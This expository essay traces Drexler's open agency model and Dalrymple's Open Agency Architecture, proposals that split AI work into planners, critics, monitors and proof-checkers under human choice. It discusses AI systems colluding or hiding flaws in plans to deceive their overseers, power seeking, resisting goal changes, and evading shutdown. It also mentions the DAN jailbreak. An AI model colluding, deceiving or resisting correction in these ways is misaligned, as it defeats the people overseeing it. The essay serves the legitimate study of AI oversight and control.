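# Open agency proposals for safe AI, 2022–2023, and why they had no working system before public funding

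## What an open agency is, and what would count as building one

In an open agency, separate AI systems and people propose, criticise, choose, carry out and monitor plans, instead of one AI agent doing all of this. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, and David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as "davidad", proposed versions of the idea in 2022 and 2023. They wanted a way to use very capable AI on large tasks without handing it control. Both published essays and diagrams, but little running code. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, took up parts of Dalrymple's version in a £59m programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

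### A factory, planned two ways

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) lists building a factory among the tasks suited to an open agency. A company could instead hand the whole job to a single AI agent. The agent receives a goal, such as a plant that makes pump housings by next autumn for under £40m, then works alone. It picks the site, draws the layout, orders the machines, hires the contractors and decides what to report to the board. Its plan may exist only as activity inside a neural network, where nobody can read it. If training has left the agent with a slightly different goal from the one the company meant, the board discovers the difference from the results.

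An open agency divides the same job into separate tasks. The company writes the goal as a prompt, with a budget and a deadline, and sends it to several AI systems that generate plans. One proposes a single-storey plant by the river, another a two-storey plant near the railway, and a third the conversion of an old warehouse. Other AI systems look for faults in the plans, such as flood risk, a supplier who cannot deliver in time, or a missing fire exit. The board reads the plans and criticisms and chooses one plan or sends everything back. Contractors and more limited AI systems then carry out the steps, each with its own budget and time limit, while monitors compare the work with the plan so that people can revise the plan. Most of the proposed plans are discarded, which Drexler regards as normal because users of generative models throw away most of what the models produce.

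Drexler describes roles and leaves open which software fills them. The same large language model could write a plan in one session and criticise a rival plan in another, so an open agency does not have to consist of small or weak AI systems. He thinks single agents may be efficient and unproblematic for board games and driving. His argument for open agencies concerns work that needs many skills over a long time.

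### What it takes to prove something about a plan

The AI critics in the factory example only give opinions. Dalrymple wanted proofs, and proofs need more equipment.

Suppose the board wants to protect the workers' hearing. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, repeats his example of a simple safety limit: a person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The factory's other numbers are illustrative.

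A *world model* is an explicit description of how the world changes in response to actions, which engineers use to predict what a plan would do. For the factory, it would cover how loud each machine is at each speed, how the walls reflect sound and how bearings wear, but it could leave out irrelevant facts such as the price of steel. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why proofs of safety usually need a world model. Without one, engineers can only verify relations between an AI system's inputs and its outputs, for instance that the control software never runs a press above a certain speed. They cannot verify that the noise will not damage anyone's hearing, because that also depends on the building.

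A *specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the language of the world model. "Keep the noise down" is too vague to qualify. Dalrymple (2024) gives a general form in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme: if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a stated range. On the factory floor, this could mean that if every machine passes inspection at six in the morning, the probability that any workstation has exceeded 80 decibels by two in the afternoon is at most 0.1 per cent.

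A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that maps the observations so far to the next action. The factory's policy might read the microphones and the order book and set the speed of each machine.

*Model checking* is automatic proof that a policy meets a specification in every case the world model allows, or within a stated probability. Testing is weaker because an engineer could simulate ten thousand shifts, find none of them too loud, and still miss a loud one that combines a hot day, a worn bearing and a rush order. A model checker has to cover that shift too. One method in Dalrymple's design, branch and bound, checks cases in groups instead of running every shift separately. In a simple version, the checker calculates an upper limit on the noise for all temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees at once. If the limit is below 80 decibels, the whole group passes. If not, the checker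 splits the group and repeats the calculation on each part. An AI system can guess where to split, and a bad guess slows the check but doesn't make the result wrong.

A *proof certificate* is a record of a proof that a small trusted program can check. For the noise limit, it could be the list of groups with the calculation for each. The program confirms that the groups cover every case and that each calculation is right. Finding the proof may take enormous computing power and an AI system that nobody trusts, but people only have to trust the checking program. Dalrymple wants that program to be simple enough for humans to understand and verify by hand. In the ARIA thesis, he calls the safeguard based on such proofs a *gatekeeper*. It lets an AI act only when its actions meet the specification.

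There remains the matter of what nobody knows. Say that three engineers disagree about how fast the bearings wear, and that their estimates put the chance of an over-loud shift at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.15 per cent. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.07 per cent, and the policy passes. But equal weights may be just as arbitrary as any others. Dalrymple would use a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions for situations in which nobody can justify a single one, and he requires the guarantee to hold for every member:

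P(too loud) ≤ 0.001 for every distribution P in the set.

"Convex" means that the set also contains every mixture of its members. A mixture can never be worse than its worst member, so the policy fails here because of the estimate of 0.15 per cent. Dalrymple often uses the word *infra-Bayesian*, mostly to mean using credal sets and worst-case expectations in place of one probability distribution.

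This proof about the world model applies to the factory only so far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this limit in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand per shift, even a flawless proof guarantees only 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent, over a year of 365 shifts. This is why Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit the world model itself.

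It also costs money and time. Researchers call the extra cost, delay or lost performance from building an AI system more safely its *alignment tax*. Kolly and Segerie put a high alignment tax first in their list of criticisms of the plan.

### Two proposals, one name

Drexler's *open agency model* is the general arrangement of roles. Under it, a factory's board, for example, may accept a plan without requiring a proof, because the text is readable, the AI critics found no serious fault and the steps are small enough to reverse. Dalrymple's *Open Agency Architecture* (OAA), which he set out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), keeps the division of roles and adds a formal world model, formal specifications and a policy that must pass model checking before deployment. An OAA would be an open agency, but most open agencies would not meet these formal requirements.

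The names are easy to confuse, and the people involved have not always kept them apart. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple took the phrase "open agency" and many of the high-level ideas from Drexler's model. Yet Dalrymple's post appeared two months before Drexler's essay, in which Drexler once writes "open-agency architecture" when he means the roles. LessWrong, the forum that carried most of these texts, has a topic page called *Open Agency Architecture* that credits a single "OAA" to both men, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, has the same wording. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his old post saying that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper noun, though he still considered the ARIA programme's design to be an open agency architecture.

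An open agency may exist in Drexler's sense but not in Dalrymple's.

### AI at the end of 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Dalrymple published his post on 20 December. Language models that winter mostly produced text in response to users' requests. Programs that let a model prompt itself in a loop and pursue a task unattended became popular only in the spring of 2023.

Drexler and Dalrymple both reasoned from systems of this kind but drew different lessons. Drexler was encouraged that the AI systems that looked most general were not agents with goals of their own. They offered many answers and left someone else to choose, which is roughly what planners are meant to do in an open agency. He acknowledged that a language model can play the part of an agent, and that some had already produced threats against perceived enemies while doing so. Dalrymple expected AI assistants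 to help people read formal specifications, but warned that their outputs were "often untruthful" and could not replace human understanding.

AI has changed a great deal since 2022. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the ARIA thesis, that AI agents produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. Assumptions that looked cautious in 2022, such as how much of the modelling humans would have to do by hand, may look odd now because of this change alone.

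### Four levels of realisation

Whether anyone has "built" an open agency depends on how much has to exist first. A scale of four levels helps:

1. *Essay or diagram.* Someone has described the parts and how they connect, and there is nothing to run. Dalrymple's 2022 post is at this level, and he labelled it an early draft. A year later *Gaia Network* (2023), a proposal for reaching the OAA in small steps, still described it as a "conceptual architecture". Plans for a prototype belong here too, including Deger Turan's *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* of May 2023.
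2. *Component code.* Software exists for part of the design. Kolly and Segerie mention COOL-MC, a tool that can prove properties of AI agents trained to play Atari games. That helps with the check. An OAA would still need systems to build the world model of something less tidy than a video game.
3. *Working prototype.* Running code joins at least a world model, a specification, a plan generator and a check, and other people can test it. It could be tiny. A simulated workshop with two machines and a noise limit would do.
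4. *Benchmark.* There is a fixed task with public scoring and results from ordinary methods to beat, so that rival teams can compete on it. Dalrymple's thesis aims at something like this when it asks for controllers with verified safety bounds that also outperform uncertified ones.

The gap between the first level and the third was clear from the start. A commenter on Dalrymple's post argued that if credal sets could do what the plan needed, a minimal toy example should show it. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and had such an example on his list of things to demonstrate.

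DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero runs well but falls short of level 3. Dalrymple cites it as an example of the separation he wants, because it learns a model of the game and then uses that model to plan. But its training does nothing to make the model readable, and its moves come without proofs.

Level 3 requires more than Drexler's model does. A set of language models that propose and criticise, with a person choosing among the results, can fill all his roles without an explicit world model. Drexler says that people who use AI to plan a trip and then book it already follow this pattern, and he claims that it scales. His short essay *Role Architectures* (2023) develops the idea with language models in the various roles. For his version, a fair comparison with a single agent on a large task would be more informative than another demonstration that language models can fill the roles.

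Dalrymple and colleagues also use numbered scales, from 0 to 5 for world models and from 0 to 7 for specifications. Their scales rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if implemented successfully, whereas the four levels above measure only how much has been built. For example, a specification that captures everything humans might want in every context gets the top mark of 7, although nobody has written one.

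### Main documents, 2022–2026

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2022 | *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* |
| 22 February 2023 | *The Open Agency Model* |
| 30 March 2023 | *Role Architectures* |
| 19 April 2023 | *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* |
| 10 May 2023 | *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* |
| 20 December 2023 | *Gaia Network* |
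| February 2024 | *Safeguarded AI*, programme thesis, version 1.0 |
| May 2024 | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* |
| May 2026 | *Safeguarded AI*, programme thesis, version 2.0 |

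## Drexler's open agency model, 2019 to 2023

The open agency model grew out of Drexler's objection to how people imagined advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) argued that people had extrapolated from human minds because real AI was rudimentary when they started discussing the subject. He wanted to start from the AI systems that existed by 2018, some of which were better than people at particular tasks. In January 2019 he published a book-length report with the same title at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

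### AI as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems by the services they provide to people, such as translation. Drexler thinks a translation system could become far better than any human translator and still be safe, since translating well doesn't require a system to have plans for the world.

The most important service in Drexler's account is the development of new services. A hospital that needs software to read a new kind of scan can use a development service to produce it, without needing an artificial mind that can learn radiology. Over time the collection of services can cover more and more tasks, even if no single service can do them all. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*. Agents are only one kind of product in this model. AI also speeds up AI research through many separate tools, without any one system having to rewrite itself.

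Drexler didn't claim that services would be safe by default. He gave a section to the risks, including the risk that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent. He also wanted further study of how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

Drexler recalled in a July 2023 retrospective that OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after his 2019 report. GPT-2's successors seemed to conflict with the report's picture of AI services as separate products, because one model could translate, write code and draft a business plan. The open agency model avoids this problem by dividing up roles instead of abilities.

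### The argument about collusion

Dividing work among AI systems helps little if the systems collude. A system that people can't trust may give a false answer that looks right, and a second system asked to check it might help deceive them. Drexler thought AI safety researchers had accepted this objection without examining it and had therefore neglected a promising class of designs. He answered it in three pages of the 2019 report, at greater length in a 2022 forum post on superintelligence without collusion, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

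His argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a conspiracy succeeds depends on its circumstances, for AI systems as for people.
2. Developers control most of these circumstances, because they decide how to train each system, what it remembers and which other systems it can reach.
3. Developers have ordinary reasons to want the circumstances that make collusion hard.
4. They can therefore get answers from a group of untrusted systems that deserve more trust than the answers of any one member.

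The 2022 post has six pairs of circumstances:

| Collusion is easier when | Developers can arrange that | Ordinary reason to do so |
|---|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many have to | more proposals give better answers |
| it survives a defector | one defector ruins it | any critic can flag a bad answer |
| the systems share a history and goals | they have different training and opposed goals | fault-finders catch more errors |
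| they communicate freely | information flows through a few channels | engineers want few hidden dependencies |
| they deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's moves | each answer is a single move by a fixed model with no memory of earlier ones | results are stable |
| they all know these circumstances | each knows only what its task requires | training can focus on the task |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the third row matters. Suppose a planner has hidden a flaw in a factory plan, and each critic has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. With one critic, the flaw goes unreported 80 per cent of the time. With 20 critics that succeed or fail independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. But if the 20 critics are copies that always respond alike, the chance is still 80 per cent.

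Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the best-known pessimist about advanced AI, objected in the comments on the 2022 post. He wrote that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to imagine that people can get them to defect. Each could model how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if enough of them seem likely to do the same. If he is right, restricting their communication may achieve little, because they could cooperate without exchanging messages.

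Drexler replied that nobody had stated the assumptions behind such claims, and that dismissing promising approaches would require something like a theorem. In the post he had quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who asked for an explicit argument in 2015, and Drexler said he still hadn't seen one seven years later. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but doubted that current training methods would produce such a set.

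Drexler claims that some arrangements resist collusion, and he is right that one arrangement's failure to resist it doesn't refute him. But this claim is weak for anyone who has to build something. Adam Jermyn, another commenter, said that people choosing between research directions need to know which are likely to work. He thought it reasonably likely that copies of one model would collude, and knew of no way to prevent it. He also doubted that developers could restrict communication between models on the internet, and thought that language models trained on so much of the same text would probably share knowledge.

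Drexler agreed that copies of an AI system need careful handling. For some purposes, he wrote, designers should count several copies as a single source of information. They could deny the copies a shared clock, which would make it harder to coordinate the timing of their actions, and re-run a copy from a saved state many times to probe for deception. Many roles, such as planner and critic, call for systems that aren't copies. He also thought the usual goal of alignment research, a single system that people can trust, was riskier than anything he was suggesting. His precautions are sensible, but he offered no data on how well they work, or on how different two language models are when trained on much the same text.

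Dalrymple found the argument convincing, but he thought preventing collusion would take careful design and a large ensemble of AI systems. He didn't say how large. He agreed with Yudkowsky that with only two players and no further constraints, the probability of collusion would approach 1 as the systems became superintelligent. His example was AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The easiest open agency to build, with one planner and one critic, would be in much the same position.

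The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, If Anyone Builds It, applies a version of the collusion objection to using AI to solve alignment. Its page *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* argues that if people build an aligned superintelligence, the misaligned systems that helped them will never get another chance at control. Untrusted systems may therefore have the strongest reason to collude when giving the help Drexler most wanted from them. Evidence about how groups of AI agents behave came only with the language-model systems of 2023 to 2026.

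### From a prompt to a revised plan

Drexler published *The Open Agency Model* in February 2023. The company that wants a factory can serve as the example again.

The board's prompt can include more than text. Drexler mentions rough sketches and precedents, so the board might attach drawings of its last plant. Running each planner many times with different random numbers is enough to get varied plans, even from one model.

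The planners have to write their plans down because other systems must carry them out, and those systems can't act on the activity inside the planners' neural networks. This makes plans readable to some degree without any advance in interpretability research, though people may still fail to see what a plan would lead to. Drexler therefore wants evaluators to favour plans with clear explanations that stand up to scrutiny. But in a comment, he accepts that models may exchange messages no human can read while they draft and test proposals, since even human engineers need more than ordinary language to design things.

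Drexler wants the critics that compare the plans to be diverse and independent, for the same reasons as in the collusion argument. His essay was less clear about who chooses a plan. In the comments, one reader worried that people would slow every decision down. Another pointed to arrows in the diagram that bypass the humans, and argued that an AI model of people's preferences could do the evaluating. The first reader accepted this. A month later, in his essay on role architectures, Drexler wrote that choice is a human function and that AI supports it with evaluation and explanation.

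Another commenter calculated how little information people contribute by choosing among plans. A serious plan contains at least kilobytes of information. Even if people could read four billion plans, picking one would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, because 2³² is about 4.3 billion. A board that picks one of three plans supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The commenter preferred repeated feedback. If the planners produced the same four billion plans two at a time and people picked the better plan in each pair, their choices would supply two billion bits. Drexler's model includes revision, so a board that sends a plan back with comments conveys far more than one that only picks a plan. Still, the calculation shows that most of what makes a plan good has to come from the planners and critics. The model therefore needs Drexler's starting assumption that AI systems usually do approximately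 what people intend.

Once the work begins, the small steps and the monitors give the board chances to change course. If the ground by the river is too soft, the board should find out after the first trial pit, while the warehouse is still for sale.

### Agents and agencies compared

Drexler compares a single agent with an open agency on four of the standard problems in AI safety. The most detailed criticism came from a commenter on the essay who thought Drexler's single agent was a straw man.

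An AI system is *corrigible* if it is willing to let people correct it or change its goals. Drexler says that an agent with a goal may defend it, whereas a planning model takes whatever goal is in its prompt. The commenter replied that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. I think this is the best of the four objections. Giving each planner a new prompt may be easy, but the agency as a whole could still be hard to redirect because of its contracts, budgets and half-finished work.

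On *interpretability*, Drexler contrasts an agent's hidden plans with an agency's written ones. But a single agent can write out its plans too, and the commenter expected any sane developer to insist on it. Drexler's essay suggests a reply that he doesn't state. In an agency, other systems carry out the same text that the board approves, whereas an agent that writes a plan for the board and then does the work itself may do something else. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't protect against a plan that is deceptive as written. The commenter thought developers of either kind of system would have to examine the neural activity behind a plan to rule that out.

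*Power seeking* means trying to gain resources or influence that people did not mean to grant. Drexler says that open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, and that tasks in an agency come with limits on time and money. The commenter saw no reason a developer couldn't set the same limits for a single agent. Another commenter expected the parts of an agency to face immense pressure to get larger budgets, as departments do in human organisations. So the limits probably matter less than who sets them, and an agency can at least give that job to someone other than the system that spends the money.

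Drexler's last comparison concerns *alignment*, by which he means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He writes that people may have only one chance to set a dominant agent's goals, but can keep developing and redirecting the systems in an agency. The commenter answered that people may also have only one chance to deploy a generally intelligent agency if collusion remains possible. This comparison therefore depends entirely on the collusion argument.

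Drexler concluded that separate roles, small steps and visible plans could make imperfect alignment methods work better and make failures less catastrophic. He also accepted that dangerous agents might still emerge in a world full of open agencies, and that stopping them might take human coordination that is hard to achieve.

### Soares's objection to dividing the work

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, had objected to AI services before the open agency model existed. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) replied to an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler. He expected that either the separate services would lack the heart of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself.

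The factory example shows why this objection is serious. A planner that could design a plant beyond the ability of any human engineer would have to anticipate how suppliers, inspectors and the board would act. Even if its assigned role is only to plan, a system that can do this may also be able to write a plan that serves another goal and still wins the board's approval.

Dalrymple quoted Soares's objection in the comments on his own post, where both he and Drexler answered it. Drexler attributed the quote to "GTP-Nate", either as a joke or because he confused it with an imitation of Soares by the language model GPT-3.5 in the same thread. He replied that he had never assumed the systems were weak. They could be superintelligent, he argued, but collusion among them would be fragile under conditions that are natural to arrange. This answers the charge that the systems must be too weak, but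 he also concedes that one of them may be dangerous and relies on the others to catch it. A reader who rejects the collusion argument therefore has no reason to accept his reply.

Dalrymple relied on proof instead. The highly capable part of his architecture would do the engineering, and people would use formal specifications and model checking to point it at the right objective. Soares had also complained that services only "route around" the central problem. Dalrymple didn't mind that description if the central problem was to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He considered his plan a necessary compromise because time was short and theory hadn't advanced far enough. Another commenter thought this definition of the central problem set the bar too high. The commenter defined it as building a system that gains new understanding and does something impressive with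 it without killing anybody, and thought Dalrymple's plan would have to solve that too.

Soares also expected integrated AI systems to improve rapidly and end the world before people with divided systems could save it. Yudkowsky raised the same concern in a comment on the 2022 post, asking what anyone would do with safe but weak systems when stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks. People could use them to build strong defences before a hostile system appeared, so that it could achieve little, whatever it planned. Drexler himself described this as an outline of a strategy. It works only if the defenders start early and get the resources, and dividing AI into roles does not guarantee either condition.

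### Language models in the roles

Drexler's March 2023 essay on role architectures brought the model closer to software that people could already use. At the time, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had developed a hostile persona called Sydney, and users had found a prompt, known as DAN, that made ChatGPT ignore its rules. Drexler blamed this misbehavior on the way companies deployed the models. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types into it, but a model that checks factory drawings for fire exits receives only drawings and returns only a list of faults. He thought it was much easier to make a model behave acceptably in one such role than in every possible situation.

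Drexler also wanted tasks to be *episodic*, meaning that the model starts each task in the same state and retains nothing afterwards. Language models normally worked this way in early 2023. A model can still produce a long-term plan in a short session. Some jobs, such as adding designs to a shared engineering library, need lasting memory. For these he wanted records that people could audit, though he admitted that this might be difficult.

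Drexler anticipated an objection from the history of machine learning, where simple methods with a lot of computing power have often beaten elaborate hand-built systems. He replied that this lesson concerns how researchers build and train models. A model that can do everything still needs different instructions for different jobs, and designing the division of labour can help. Extra roles also require few resources, because a new role may need only a new prompt, and cross-checks use processor time instead of salaried staff.

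Drexler didn't resolve a conflict between low cost and protection against collusion. If one model fills every role with different prompts, the planner and its critics have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, but the collusion argument requires systems that differ from one another. The cheapest open agency therefore has the weakest protection against collusion, and a company that wanted better protection would have to pay for separately trained models.

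### What Drexler left unspecified

Neither of the 2023 essays contains an algorithm, a software interface, a measure of success or an experiment. A programmer building an open agency from them would have to decide how many planners and critics to use, and how to tell whether the critics were independent. The essays give no format for a plan and no rule for when a monitor should stop the work. The commenter who criticised the four comparisons said the proposal didn't seem technically grounded, and asked for a proper comparison with single agents, drawing on control theory, game theory, mechanism design and other fields. Someone else asked how an open agency would know which projects deserve a company's money, or what to tell its customers.

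A lack of tools can't fully explain why no one ran an experiment. Drexler cited LangChain, a software library for chaining language-model calls together, and noted that open-source tools for combining several models with memory were spreading. A small team could have run a first comparison with a single model that spring.

Drexler did not treat the model as an invention that needed a demonstration. He reasoned that every large human undertaking already divides work among people who propose, evaluate, decide and act, and he expected the way people already used AI to plan a trip to scale up to larger tasks too. Because the model was so familiar, one reader of his essay asked what it added beyond giving an organisation AI tools.

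Whether the approach scales depends on how well people can judge what the AI systems propose. A traveller can check a flight in a minute, and a bad hotel does little harm. The board of a drug company can't judge a new molecule by reading about it, so it has to rely on critics that may share the planner's mistakes, and it may learn of an error only after patients have taken the drug.

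## Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture of December 2022

Dalrymple's design would have a proof where Drexler's board relies on AI critics. He posted it on 20 December 2022 with a warning that it was an early draft. He thought it was probably worth reading, though he could have made it clearer, more compelling and more complete, and he asked interested readers to write to him. He was less sure of the detailed components than of the general shape.

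Dalrymple's post was very short for a plan of this size. LessWrong lists a reading time of four minutes for the post and 21 minutes for the explanation that Kolly and Segerie published four months later. One of them later recalled skimming the post for 15 minutes, not really understanding it, and deciding that the plan could never work, before reconsidering.

### A stopgap for the acute risk period

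Dalrymple asked how best to build an AI system that would ethically end the *acute risk period* without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. Alignment researchers define the acute risk period as the time when somebody could build an AI system that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, and nobody can reliably prevent it. In a comment, Dalrymple described his proposed system as a defence against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He would have preferred AI that people could trust as they trust a virtuous person, but he feared that AGI would come first.

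His system was therefore meant to be temporary. The coalition that founded it might let its top-level policy run for some number of decades. A longer limit would give people more time to solve alignment properly but increase the danger of *lock-in*, in which the system makes choices that later generations can't undo. What the system would do in those decades remained open. Kolly and Segerie mention "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as possible defences.

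The design separates three activities. First, people and AI systems build a world model from scientific data and work out what the people affected want. AI systems then use that model to plan, and acting in the real world comes last. Dalrymple cited the game-playing program MuZero as a precedent. He argued that a single network trained end to end isn't always the most capable design, and wrote that MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, although OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4 yet.

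The separation also gives people a place to intervene. In a comment, Dalrymple wrote L for what AI systems learn, H for what humans understand and W for large effects on the world. He wanted the route from L to W to pass through H:

f : L → H and g : H → W, so that the whole route is g ∘ f.

In Dalrymple's design, people would discard whatever the machines had learned that didn't fit into human understanding. He thought this was feasible for world models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best way to play can be far beyond anything a human understands. His design therefore has people read the world model and uses a program to check the policy.

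### One decision, step by step

The post has no worked example, so this section uses a small invented one. A river runs past a town, some farms and the site where the company from the earlier example wants its factory. The town, the farmers and the company have to agree how to manage the embankments, pumps and floodgates for the next ten years. Dalrymple had planetary-scale infrastructure in mind, but managing the river requires the same components.

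An *agenda-setting system* helps the parties' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. The town may ask for dry streets, the farmers for dry fields at planting time, and the company for permission to build. This step does not yet involve any proofs.

*Modellers* are AI services that turn data on rain, soil and river flow into a formal world model, while people review the results much as programmers review each other's code. Kolly and Segerie expected this step to need language models close to AGI, which would search about two million scientific papers for the few relevant ones. They also expected people to check the world model line by line. To keep the world model manageable, its level of detail would vary from place to place. For example, it would need enough chemistry to rule out an explosion where a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, but could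 ignore the molecules in an empty room.

Some modellers instead look for scenarios that the current model allows but a human would find astonishing, such as a flood that covers the high street and leaves the cellars dry. A hydrologist who sees this can correct the model. Humans must still judge whether the model is right, and no proof can replace that judgement.

A *version-control system*, like the software programmers use to track changes to shared code, records who edited each part of the model and who has approved it. It also records where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. If three hydrologists disagree about how heavy the next decade's storms will be, the model can keep all three accounts.

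*Elicitors* help the parties express what they want in the language of the world model. One requirement Kolly and Segerie give as an example is not increasing anyone's probability of dying. Some elicitors work against the others by looking for outcomes that meet every written requirement but that people would hate. One might point out that the town's streets stay dry and nobody drowns if the policy first moves everybody out. The representatives then add a requirement that residents can stay. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation asks for several people to review and sign off the requirements, and for automated attempts to find loopholes in them.

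The requirements also have a version-control system, because they depend on the model. If the hydrologists replace the single variable "flood" with separate variables for river water and rainwater, someone has to rewrite every requirement that mentions floods. People then approve the new wording, still without proof that it expresses what they want.

The next step is planning, in which *model-based reinforcement learning* trains a neural network by trial and error inside the world model, rewarding it when events turn out as the parties asked. Since the parties want different things, the training produces many policies, each for a different weighting of their wishes. Kolly and Segerie add that language models could suggest initial strategies so that the training doesn't start from nothing.

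During this training, a *verified simulator* searches for ways the current policy could go wrong and gives the learner pessimistic versions of events to practise on. Ordinary adversarial training is similar but can miss the worst case. Dalrymple's simulator would use a certified form of branch and bound, a method of checking cases in groups, so its worst cases would come with guarantees. This is the first stage of the process that uses proof. The checker may prove, for instance, that under a certain policy the chance of a flooded town stays below the agreed limit in every version of the model.

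If several policies pass, a *bargaining solver* calculates how good each one is for each party and picks one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another. It takes any random numbers it needs from a public source such as drand, so that anybody can verify that nobody rigged the draw. People still have to decide who counts as a party. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the parties to a worldwide bargain would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get. One commenter on their explanation suspected that bargaining would dominate the upper levels of planning, and that formal requirements and bargaining over short-term plans might be enough without the rest of the architecture.

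In a *human review*, the parties get reports on what the chosen policy would do and on what would happen without it. They then vote on whether to deploy it. Dalrymple suggests a weighted majority, or another rule if a weighted majority prefers it. Kolly and Segerie place other safety techniques at this stage, including attempts to understand the policy's neural network. Model checking might make these techniques unnecessary, but Dalrymple expects at least one party to want them.

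The *deployed policy* makes high-level decisions, such as that the meadow gates must be open by Friday night, then hands the job to narrower policies that control one pump or steer one inspection boat for a short time. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones, far less than Dalrymple's decades. Many separate estimators infer the river's state from the sensors, which makes it harder for any one of them to pass on a false picture. If the parties dislike the result, they can delete the top-level policy and start again.

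The narrow policies are a weak spot in the written design. The top-level policy sets their goals, and Kolly and Segerie describe training them in detailed simulations of small parts of the world. But the narrow policies are created after the vote, and neither text explains what must be proved about them or who must prove it, so a town might have a strong certificate for its flood strategy but none for the program that operates the gates.

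### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple thought the plan would work if four hypotheses were true. He found all four quite plausible, at least compared with the assumptions behind other long-term hopes for AI safety.

The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people and AI systems can build a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that a group of humans can understand as well as humans understand existing science. Dalrymple admitted that MuZero doesn't support this hypothesis, since people can't read its model. Still, he thought building such a world model was much more likely to work than extracting hidden knowledge from a trained neural network.

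Someone could refute it by showing that for some essential subject, such as how people respond to a new technology, every model that humans can follow predicts too poorly to support a useful guarantee. Showing that the model would be too expensive could also refute it, since the planner has to train inside the model. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple believed the modelling would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but they list several difficulties. Much scientific knowledge isn't in a form that a computer can run, and the model would need one mathematical language for systems as different as smooth physical flows and step-by-step processes. They also knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, told them that only three people in the world fully understood the main series of texts on it. This is a serious problem because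 the plan needs many experts to review the model, although easier software could hide some of the mathematics from them.

Dalrymple's *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that humans can write down a set of understandable features of the future such that humanity is probably safe if all of them stay close to their ideal values, and that existing science provides the means to keep them there. One convincing scenario in which all these safety requirements are met and humanity is still ruined would refute a proposed set. If people kept finding such scenarios after every repair, the hypothesis itself would look false. It would also fail if the requirements were too strict for any technology to meet.

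The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* has a technical part and a political part. The technical part is that automatic methods can prove useful bounds on what a trained policy will do in the world model. It would fail if checking became infeasible for any policy capable enough to matter, or if the bounds were too loose for any policy to pass. Kolly and Segerie weren't sure that methods limited to simple environments could scale up within a few years. A later reviewer of their explanation doubted that anybody could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and thought a useful system would have to do at least that.

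The political half of Dalrymple's hypothesis requires the method to work soon enough that switching to it would benefit everyone in a coalition large enough to make the switch. Even a perfect checker could therefore arrive too late. A mathematical result wouldn't settle whether this condition is met, because it depends on what companies and governments are doing at the time.

The *Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis* is that developers can set up reinforcement learning with a deadline so that agents perform well and avoid lock-in. Dalrymple was fairly confident of this thesis. Kolly and Segerie describe a reward that turns negative after the deadline unless the agent has stopped and left things in order. They quote a remark comparing this to a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. The agent has no reason to resist the timer because stopping on time earns it the best score.

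But an agent can do permanent damage before its deadline. A gate controller with a one-week task might protect the town by flooding a nature reserve that will take a century to recover. Experiments would count strongly against the thesis if high-scoring agents regularly did such things under every deadline and reward their developers tried. Kolly and Segerie mention other limits that could help, such as confining an agent to one area or requiring several policies to agree, as an aircraft's redundant computers do.

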